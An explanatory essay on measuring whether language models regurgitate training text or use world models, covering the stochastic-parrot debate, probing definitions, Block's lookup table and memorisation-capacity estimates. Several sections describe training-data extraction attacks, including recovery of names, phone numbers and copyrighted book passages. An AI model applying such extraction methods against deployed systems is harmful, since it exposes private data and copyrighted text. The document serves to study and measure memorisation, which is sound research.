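# Measuring how far a language model repeats its training text or uses a world model, and what such a measure could do for AI regulation

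## What do regurgitation and a world model mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People disagree about what happens inside a model when it produces a correct answer. Some think it recycles its training text. Others think it has learned an internal model of the things the text describes, called a *world model*, and uses that to answer. The dispute matters for copyright and for how far we should expect a model's good results to carry over to untested situations.

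### How a language model learns and writes

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, the training program calculates the error as −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program then adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this process across the whole collection of text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of data.

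To generate text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These two steps then repeat with the longer text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, which changes its parameters but not this process.

A finished model stores numbers, called parameters, rather than files of text, so it has to rebuild any text it recites from those numbers. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) explains that training can reduce a model's error by getting it to generalise, which means learning patterns that also hold for new text, or by getting it to memorise. The error score is the same either way, and a network can go from memorising to generalising. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment on modular addition (the arithmetic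 of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2), in which a network first memorised sums, then learned a general method, and finally lost what it had memorised.

### Where the words came from, and how the model got there

The popular contrast between parroting and understanding mixes two questions. The question about origin is whether the output depends on a specific training text, so that the model would have written something else without it. The question about computation is whether the network represents the *state* of the situation, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next, and uses that representation to produce the output. Four cases show how the answer to one question can leave the other open.

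| Case | Does it depend on a specific training text? | Does the network represent the state? |
|---|---|---|
| A recited poem | Yes | No |
| A recalled fact | On texts that state it, often on no single one | The answer alone does not show it |
| A sum done by a shortcut rule | No | No |
| A chess move chosen from a represented board | Usually not | Yes |

The poem is a clear example of *regurgitation*, which is output that reproduces a specific memorised training text word for word or nearly so. *Memorisation* is a broader term for any information the model stores about a specific training text that general knowledge of such texts would not provide.

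Even a recalled fact is hard to classify under these definitions. Thousands of pages give Canberra as the capital of Australia, and deleting any one of them would not change a model's answer. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, places repeating a fact at one end of a scale, imitating a writer's style further along, and writing a new creative story at the far end. It roughly defines memorisation as learning that involves little generalisation, and notes that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation.

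A network could add two-digit numbers column by column without ever carrying. It would get 52 + 34 right but give 85 for 57 + 38. The rule works for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, including in sums that appear nowhere in the training data. Such a rule is a *heuristic*, a shortcut that gives right answers in many cases without representing the situation the question is about. The network is neither copying nor using a world model, so the popular contrast between the two leaves it out. This is a problem because language models may rely on heuristics for a good deal of what they do.

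The chess move belongs at the world-model end. After thirty moves, the position on the board has quite likely never occurred before, so a network that reliably picks good moves needs some representation of where the pieces are. But a network could also recite a famous game from memory while keeping an accurate record of the board, so showing that it copied does not imply that it lacks such a representation.

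### The stochastic parrot and the case against it

The sceptical position takes its name from Bender and colleagues, who called a language model a "stochastic parrot", where *stochastic* means governed by chance. On their description, the model stitches together forms of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that languages pair forms with meanings, and that a system trained only on the forms has no access to the meanings. In their view, readers supply the coherence, because they are used to picturing an author with beliefs and intentions behind any text they understand, and do so even when there is no author. Models had scored highly on tests of language understanding, but Bender and colleagues cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the questions and showed that the high scores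 had depended on them.

According to the parrot passage in the 2021 paper, a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Many people take "parrot" to mean "copier", but the stitching described in the passage can produce a sentence nobody has written before. The paper also discusses the extraction of private details from training data, as a separate risk that does not depend on how coherent the text seems.

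*Representation in large language models* (2025) considers one reading of the parrot claim, that a language model works as a lookup table (a stored list of inputs with their outputs). It objects that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. This objection is decisive against a pure lookup table but much weaker against a parrot that uses rules, since the addition shortcut that omits carrying also gets many new sums right.

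The opposing view is that the same training procedure can produce a world model. To predict the next token well, a model often needs facts that the preceding words leave unstated. In a list of chess moves, what can come next depends on where the pieces are, so a network that tracks the board will predict better than one that has only statistics about which moves tend to follow which. Since training favours whatever lowers the error, the network may learn to track the board even though nobody designed it to. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) analyses at length an early example from Radford and colleagues (2017). They trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activity indicated whether the reviewer was pleased, as accurately as the best sentiment predictors of the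 day.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post from this side of the dispute, argues that the parrot description fitted the language models of around 2010, which predicted each word from the few before it. According to the post, the description can be true of today's models only if they have no meaningful internal states. A commenter recalls that an earlier paper by Bender and Koller said no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Models now complete much harder sums, so that prediction about performance was wrong, but a correct "eight" could still come from memory, a shortcut or real arithmetic.

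Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, hold that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system intelligent, and Bender still says in an El Español interview, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that there is no mind behind the text. No test score could refute a claim stated that way. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts sixteen logically possible positions on whether these models grasp meaning, five of which have had defenders. But the narrower claim that the network contains no model of the world can be tested by experiment once somebody defines what would count as one.

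### What would count as a world model

Li and colleagues offer a definition for this purpose, and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera.

Begin with the real living room in some state *w*. The camera turns the room into an image, α(*w*), and the network turns the image into commands for the motors. Cut the network somewhere in the middle and its work falls into two stages. The first, *f*₁, turns the image into a pattern of internal activity; the second, *f*₂, turns that activity into motor commands. Now draw a floor plan with the robot's position on it, and let φ be the rule that leads from the real room to the plan, something a person with a pencil could apply. The network contains the floor plan as a world model if a simple function *g* can read the same plan off the internal activity:

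φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

Mapping the room directly to the plan must give the same result as going through the camera, the first half of the network and then the readout.

The function *g* has to be simple. If it could be any function, anything would pass, because we could choose any *g* and call its output a model. If *g* were very complicated, it might do the computation itself, and its success would be little evidence about the network. So *g* has to come from a limited class fixed in advance, most often the linear functions, which are weighted sums of the activity values. Researchers call this kind of readout, trained on the network's activity, a *probe*. The rule φ also has to be simple, or at least something a person can describe.

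The world model also has to be *learned*. If the camera hung from the ceiling, its image would already be almost a floor plan, and we would learn nothing about the network from finding a plan inside it. Li and colleagues therefore require that no comparably simple function can get the plan directly from the input. Gurnee and Tegmark read places and dates out of language models in 2023, but statistics on which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of geography. On this definition, their result did not yet establish that the models had learned the map.

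A similar worry applies to the output. If the robot's job were to print floor plans, finding one inside it would be unsurprising. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* when no simple function can recover it from the output either.

The final question is whether the network uses its world model. Internal activity has so many dimensions that a linear probe may well find a floor plan that the second half of the network never uses. A world model is *causal* if it determines at least some aspect of the output, as the robot's position on the plan determines how it moves. Radford's team had tested this for their sentiment neuron by fixing its value while the network wrote. The text came out negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it was a causal model of only one aspect of the text.

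Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, and Li and colleagues take a loose fit as evidence for a world model that explains part of the behaviour. For instance, researchers have found both an internal representation of the board and brittle shortcuts in networks trained on the board game Othello. A network that represents its world can therefore still rely on many heuristics.

The definition is also deliberately modest, requiring only a representation of the current state and not the ability to simulate what an action would lead to. Other current uses of the term concern how states change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world follow one another. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a "language world model" is a text generator that predicts what an environment, such as a computer terminal,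 will return after an action. That term describes what the whole system does, and a system can do this well without containing anything Li and colleagues would call a world model. A claim that a product "is" or "has" a world model therefore means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

### Block's lookup table

Accuracy isn't part of the definition either. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. Philosophers have argued for decades about a much larger table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used such a table as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

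1. Two parties can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. In some of these conversations one party's contributions are all sensible. A large enough team with enough time and money could, in principle, list every conversation of that sort.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, and continues in the same way.
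4. This machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed.
5. It would nonetheless have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies is the wit of the programmers who wrote them down.
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. It also matters how the responses come about.

Block supports the fifth step with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Once we know this, we can't judge his own ability from his play. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to the present debate and describes Block's machine, now nicknamed "Blockhead", as retrieving and regurgitating answers from a gigantic memory. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour accounts for its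 lack of intelligence, and that its inner process is irrelevant.

The more damaging reply is that the machine would be too large to build. Block himself assumes about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred of them in an hour's conversation, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That seems right as philosophy, but it is little help to someone assessing an actual machine.

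*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) estimates how long a conversation a physical machine could sustain using only a table of stored replies. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so the length it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits and generously raises this to 10²⁰⁰. That much storage covers conversations of about 670 bits, which is less than a minute of talk at roughly one bit per character of English. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit to about 27 seconds for any physically possible table, because a signal must have time to cross the store before the reply is due. A table with a radius of a mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds.

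The same arithmetic applies to a language model. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits, enough to store a complete table of conversations about 41 bits long, or eight words. So a language model is not using a complete table when it carries on a long exchange about an unfamiliar subject.

This is encouraging for tests of behaviour, with reservations. Shieber's proof needs questions drawn at random from everything a judge could ask. Under that condition, a thousand test conversations are ample. If the pass mark is three quarters, a system that can handle less than half of all possible conversations will pass about once in 10²⁷ trials. Ordinary tests of language models instead use a fixed list of questions, often a published one, and a machine needs only a table with a thousand entries to pass a test of a thousand known questions. High marks are evidence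 against memorisation only to the extent that the questions are new to the model and not close variants of something it has seen.

The other reservation is that ruling out the table does not establish a world model. Block suggested that, to save memory, one could build a hybrid with a modest store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" for everything else. A well-informed sceptic would now describe language models in roughly this way, and Shieber's limit does not rule out such a hybrid, because tricks take up little room. Behavioural tests can still expose a hybrid by using cases where the tricks and the true state of affairs give different answers, such as 57 + 38 for a network that does not carry. Tests of whether a model tracks the state of a world use this method. The alternative is to examine the model's internal workings.

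### One output, one domain or the whole model

A measure of any of this also needs an object, and there are three candidates.

A measure of regurgitation or world-model use could describe a single output. Regurgitation is naturally judged this way, because a given paragraph either reproduces a training text or does not, whatever the model does elsewhere. The use of a representation can also be judged for a single output, for example by asking whether a network playing a board game used its record of the board to choose a particular move.

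A measure could instead describe a domain, such as chess, addition or the geography of Europe. World models seem to be specific to domains like these. Li and colleagues define a *local* world model as one that operates only for some states of the world. Their example is a 2021 study of a language model tuned on English descriptions of actions in a small, closed setting. The study found internal representations of the state of that setting after each action, but nothing indicated that the model used them when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

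The public argument is mostly about whether a language model as a whole is a parrot. A single score for the whole model has to be an average over many outputs and domains, so it depends on which test items somebody chooses to include. Suppose a model recites every famous poem on request and never copies when it plays chess. It copies on 50 per cent of the test items if half ask for poems and the rest for chess moves, but on only 5 per cent if one item in twenty asks for a poem.

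## How can memorised text be measured?

The most direct way to find memorised text is to give a language model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it writes the rest. Researchers call this *extraction*. In a common version of the test, they take a passage of 100 tokens, use the first 50 as the prompt, and let the model generate 50 more by always choosing the most probable next token. If the output matches the original, they count the passage as extracted.

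*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, had memorised individual texts. Many people had assumed that models with very large training collections would not do this, because such models predict new text almost as well as the text they trained on. The researchers, who did not have the training data, used GPT-2 to generate a large number of texts and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, for instance because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than a second language model did. OpenAI helped check them, and over 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared on only one web page.

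This proved that GPT-2 had memorised texts, but showed little about how many. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, estimated that the attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001 per cent of GPT-2's training data. According to *SoK*, Carlini and others later found that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, a share 100,000 times as large. The two results come from different models and different methods, as the later experiments took their prompts from the training data itself. Nasr and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for such gaps. Prompts from the training data may draw out far more memorised text, or the earlier attacks may have produced plenty of it that nobody could verify without seeing the data. Either way, an extraction rate depends on how the model is prompted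 as well as on the model itself.

### When a completion shows only that the text was predictable

If a prompt lists "Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20 Sunday," a capable model will continue with December 21, whether or not it has seen that list before. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) report that a model still completed this passage after they had filtered it out of the training data. Their other examples include the alphabet, a repeated headline, and the terms of office of the first American presidents.

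Extraction often finds boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, for passages that the model could complete, and many of the hits were software licences and similar text. Such text recurs with small variations, so a model can learn to complete it very well without having memorised any one document.

The length of a match helps to distinguish memorised text from predictable text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches are too often common phrases. Cooper criticises the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a copyrighted book after further training on other books. Any run of five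 words in a model's output that matched any part of the book counted towards this total. The experimenters cut each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at half its length. They then asked the model under test 100 times to write the excerpt from the summary. A book with 300 excerpts therefore gets 30,000 attempts, which together contain about 100 times as much text as the book.

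Cooper objects that five words are far too few, and that a detailed summary can reveal the wording it is meant to elicit. The experimenters discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but they did not test the procedure on books the models had never seen, so we can't tell how much of the 85 to 90 per cent is coincidence. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction. The criticism matters in practice because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing the paper.

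Prompts that contain the answer are an old problem. Carlini and colleagues defined a text as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. They noted in a footnote that a model told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, which makes every sentence extractable under their definition. They found no simple fix, because a prompt can also ask the model to put a sentence into lower case. They therefore used only short prompts.

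### Comparing with texts the model never saw

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use a *matched comparison* to deal with both predictable texts and leaky prompts. They run the same test on texts the model cannot have memorised, and count a training text as memorised only if it does better than those.

The texts under test are the *candidates*. The tester compares them with *controls*, which are texts of the same format and length, from the same kind of source, that the model did not train on. Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data ends can serve as controls for earlier articles. The tester then gives each text a *score*, usually the probability that the model would generate it from the given prompt. Software can calculate this probability without generating any text, by feeding the model the true text one token at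 a time and multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each next token.

With *N* controls, the p-value of a candidate is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. The 1 added to each count is the candidate itself. If the model had never seen the candidate, and the candidate otherwise resembled the controls, all 1,000 ranks would be equally likely, so the candidate would have a 0.005 probability of ranking in the top five.

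The tester decides beforehand what rate of false positives to accept. At 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score, and our candidate scores above it. At 0.1 per cent, the candidate would have to score higher than every control, which it does not. With 999 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1000, so a stricter test needs more controls.

A p-value of 0.005 means that unseen text of the same kind would score this high at most five times in a thousand. It does not mean that there is a 99.5 per cent probability that the model has memorised the text. The limit on false alarms applies to each text separately, so someone who tested 10,000 unseen texts by this standard should expect up to about 50 false alarms.

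Comparison with control passages means the tester needs no special rule against prompts that tell the model to repeat a sentence. Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model tuned to follow instructions, to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word. It reproduced 70.1 per cent of 3,000 passages from its training data exactly, and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 newer ones. Because the model repeated the newer passages, which serve as controls, about as often as the training passages, the threshold for counting a passage as memorised rises and none meets it.

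Some researchers search by computer for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a model produce a given text, and call the text memorised if the string is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Llama cannot have memorised Brunson's remark, so passing this test is not enough to show that it memorised Gretzky's.

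I would not put much more weight than that on the example, because it is a single pair of quotations and Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the original criterion slightly to get the software to work. Brunson's prompt also shares several words with his remark, while Gretzky's shares none, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for shared words might make the Brunson case fail.

The Wikipedia experiment is much larger. It tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from articles dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, which were not. The model received 50 tokens and had to produce the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, the false-positive rate. About 24 per cent of the apparent memorisation (1.84 divided by 7.54) was therefore no more than the model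 achieves on text it has never seen. The calculation does not show which completions make up that share.

With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74 per cent for older passages and 0.04 per cent for newer ones, and the 0.04 per cent came from a single passage that turned out to contain older text. Longer endings thus gave a tenth as many completions but much better evidence of memorisation. The difference is clearer when endings are scored by probability instead of as a match or a miss. With false positives held to about 0.1 per cent, a 10-token ending had to have a probability of at least 0.95 to count as memorised, whereas a 50-token ending needed only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues counted 1.06 per cent of the short endings as memorised and 2.64 per cent of the long ones, although the short endings had produced more exact matches.

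### Whole books, and text too improbable to come out

The same idea works for a single book, although the statistics are weaker. Cooper and colleagues took four books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the data was collected. They slid a window along each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and scoring the 50 that followed. They used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. Before scoring, they removed quotations of older texts from the newer books, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, because the model had probably memorised them.

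The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A passage scores 10⁻²¹ if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is about 38 per cent, and 10⁻²⁷ if it is about 29 per cent. The model rarely exceeded these thresholds over 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose by the same author.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Share of the book memorised | Share left if the threshold is 100,000 times higher |
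|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | Almost none | Not reported |

The thresholds come from one control book rather than a random sample, so they don't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, and a different control might have given higher thresholds. This probably matters little for the three memorised books, because most of the memorised text scores far above the threshold (last column). The result for *Killer Instinct* is also reassuring, because it shows that the method does not report memorisation for every book in the training data.

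Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of being generated, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text *extractably* memorised only if it meets the threshold and can be generated within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls from 68.5 to 12.3 per cent, or 18.7 per cent if small deviations are allowed. The smaller share is more relevant to concerns about pirated copies, though the larger one is closer to a measure of what the model has stored.

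Even the larger number is a minimum, because a model can store a passage that this particular prompt does not bring out. The test limits how often it wrongly flags unseen text as memorised, but not how often it misses memorised text, so failing it is not evidence against memorisation.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found cases that seem to be of this kind. They used copies of an open model, Pythia-1B, saved at different points in its training, and followed passages that had appeared only once in its training data. The model could not complete some of these passages at step 10,000 but reproduced them nearly intact by step 19,000, without training on them again. Adding random noise to the parameters could also recover such passages. The evidence is imperfect because one of the examples is a website disclaimer and another is an automatic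 message from a chat channel, and a model could piece together either from similar texts. Still, a test on one version of a model clearly can't establish what the next version will recite.

Matched comparisons also depend on how well the controls match. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold is too low and false positives rise. If some controls contain training text, the threshold is too high and the test misses more memorised text. Some works have no good match. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, for example, so a tester must use other detective fiction or English prose in general, which supports only a looser claim.

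### Counting memorisation in bits

Extraction measures memorisation one passage at a time. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures it as an amount of information, which can be added up over a whole collection of texts.

The method used by Morris and colleagues relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability *p*, a compression program that uses the model can encode the text in about −log₂ *p* bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the shorter the code. Training on a text shortens its code because the model learns how texts of that kind usually go, which they call generalisation, or stores something about this text in particular, which they call *unintended memorisation*.

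To separate the two, they bring in a *reference model*, which represents what there is to know about such texts in general. The unintended memorisation of a text *x* is the number of bits that the model under test saves beyond the reference model:

memorisation(*x*) = H(*x* | reference) − H(*x* | reference and model)

Here H is the length of the shortest description of *x* for somebody who has the models named after the bar. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities that the two models give to the text:

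memorisation(*x*) ≈ log₂ max(*p*(model), *p*(reference)) − log₂ *p*(reference)

Suppose the reference model gives a paragraph a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so that it takes 100 bits to encode. If the model under test gives it a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the paragraph takes only 40 bits, and the unintended memorisation is the difference, 60 bits. If the reference model predicts the paragraph at least as well as the model under test, the result is zero. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A reference model that can do the calculation will predict all the digits, so a model under test that also gets them right scores zero for memorising them.

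They then measured how much a model can memorise by training small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. One string is no help in predicting another, so any bits a model saves must come from memorisation. As the number of strings grew, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

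Across the models, the limit on memorisation was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the computer memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra memory was not used to memorise data.

### What the capacity figure implies for a large model

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training collection of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store

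8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

The model's training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. Spread evenly over the text, that capacity comes to 0.0019 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so the model cannot have stored more than a small part of the text.

But a model does not spread its capacity evenly. A novel of 100,000 words takes up roughly 600 kilobytes as plain text, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold 6,000 such novels even without compression. We can therefore infer very little from the low average about whether the model has memorised a particular book.

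The calculation also extrapolates to a model with 400 times as many parameters as the largest one in the random-string experiment, which had 20 million. A model trained on real text must also use its parameters for grammar, facts and everything else it learns, which leaves less room for memorised passages than the experiment suggests. The figure of 3.6 gigabytes is therefore a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

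Other experiments have produced quite different figures. Song and Ye (2026) adapted the same method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models were tiny, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and had to learn random labels for short sequences of tokens, so only the label counted as stored information. They also trained with two techniques that discourage memorisation: strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The figure describes what these models stored under that training, and Song and Ye do not present it as an upper limit for the design.

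In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured a storage capacity of 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter, using random strings of 100 binary digits. They counted all 100 bits of a string as stored if a model predicted at least 90 per cent of its digits correctly, and none otherwise. They also found that models get better at memorising with practice. After long training on one set of random strings, their largest one-layer model could learn some new, unrelated strings after seeing them once. A model may therefore still memorise text after duplicates are removed from its training data.

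*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* shows how the counting rule can hide learning altogether. The 2026 paper measures adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model, and reports 2.00 bits per parameter in one case. With the largest dataset, one adapter reduced the number of bits needed to encode a random string from 1,068 to about 840. The measure counts only savings below the 704 bits that a random string contains, so the result was zero.

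All of these figures may be too low. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experimenters trained their models too briefly and did too little to find the best training settings. It cites an earlier study in which models stored about 1 bit per parameter after training on each fact 100 times, and 2 bits after 1,000 times. In the paper's own experiments, models could train on each fact up to 40,000 times. The experiments measured the smallest width (the number of values a model uses to represent each token) needed to memorise a set of random facts perfectly. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, this width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

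This result does not show that each parameter can hold more and more bits, because width is not the same as the number of parameters. These models also contain a table with an entry for every person, place or relation in the facts, and in this experiment the table grew along with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so much of the information must be in the table.

The exact number of bits stored per parameter makes little difference to the main conclusion about the 8-billion-parameter model. It could store 0.5 gigabytes at half a bit per parameter, or 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. If each parameter takes 16 bits of computer memory, even a perfectly efficient model could store at most 16 gigabytes, about 0.2 per cent of the size of its uncompressed training text.

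### What depends on the reference model

Morris and colleagues knew the exact probability of each random string, so they could use it as the reference. For real text, they had to choose a reference model, and the result depends on that choice. They used models trained on much more text than the model under test, including that model's own training text.

The model under test gives the earlier paragraph a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If the reference model has never seen the paragraph and gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the method counts 60 bits as memorised. If the reference model has also memorised the paragraph and gives it 2⁻⁴², the method counts only 2 bits as memorised and the other 58 as generalisation, although the model under test has not changed. Famous texts are the most likely to be in every large training collection, so this method could easily miss the memorisation of a well-known poem.

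The formula can also err in the opposite direction. If the tested model has learned to do long division and the reference model has not, the tested model will assign a much higher probability to correct answers to division problems, and the formula will count the difference as memorisation.

"Generalisation" here means only that the reference model also predicts the text, which is a much weaker property than having a world model. For example, if the reference model has learned the same shortcut as the network that adds column by column and never carries, every right answer the network gets with that shortcut counts as generalisation, just as it would if both models had learned to add properly. The bits that remain after subtracting memorisation can come from grammar, common phrases, shortcuts or an accurate representation of the situation. The method cannot distinguish between these sources,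 so a low memorisation score is not evidence of a world model.

A matched comparison does not need a second model, but it assumes that the controls are equally predictable. Both methods measure how much better the model does than a baseline that somebody has to choose.

### Is memorisation exaggerated?

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* that the usual tests overstate how much language models copy. In their example, an English speaker and a German speaker each learn a German paragraph by heart. Both can recite it, but the German speaker relies less on memory because he or she can work out many of the words from the ones before. A test based only on recitation would give both speakers the same result.

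One proposed measure counts a text as memorised only if the model predicts it better than it ever would have after training on everything except that text. This is a demanding standard, because it requires retraining the model without the text. Experiments on 18 open models, using artificial languages with controlled rules, compared this measure with the usual practice of setting one fixed level of accuracy for all texts. As the amount of training data increased and the models learned a language better, memorisation rose by the fixed level but fell by the new measure. In one experiment, the most frequent string was the first to count as memorised under the fixed level and the last under the new measure.

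To see how much this matters for real text, Ghosh and colleagues tested OLMo-1B on 10,000 strings that earlier researchers had reported as memorised by Pythia-1B. OLMo had trained on a different collection of text, but it completed 52.39 per cent of the strings with at least 90 per cent accuracy and matched or beat Pythia on 38.52 per cent. Many of these strings were sequences of dates or numbered lists. Ghosh and colleagues also found that most of the reported strings contained no sensitive personal information.

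This check has the same weakness as before, because the second model may have memorised the strings too. Both training collections come largely from public text and may overlap, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. One of the strings is the opening of a widely used software licence, which both models complete with 97 per cent accuracy. The models seem much more likely to have seen the licence many times than to have worked out its wording. The 38.52 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of strings that were merely predictable, and on the other 61 per cent Pythia was more accurate than OLMo. The evidence supports the claim that some reports of memorisation are inflated, but it does not show that most of them are wrong.

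Morris and colleagues make the stronger claim that, when the training set is large enough, all successful extraction is due to generalisation. They trained models on carefully deduplicated web text and compared how often the models completed training passages and new ones. With a small training set, the models completed every training passage. As the training set grew, that rate fell until it was almost the same as the rate for new passages.

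Cooper and colleagues reply that neither Morris and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues removed near-copies of training text from the passages they treated as new. If a model completes a passage that differs by a word or two from its training text, that may well be memorisation. They add that failing to find memorisation with one procedure does not invalidate a positive finding from another.

I think the reply is right, but the findings also conflict less than they seem to. Comparing training passages with new ones is a matched comparison, and the average difference for passages of deduplicated web text may well be close to zero. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, and Morris and colleagues deliberately removed it. Ordinary training collections contain many copies of popular texts and of quotations from them. An average close to zero over web pages is therefore compatible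 with Llama 3.1 70B having memorised two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*.

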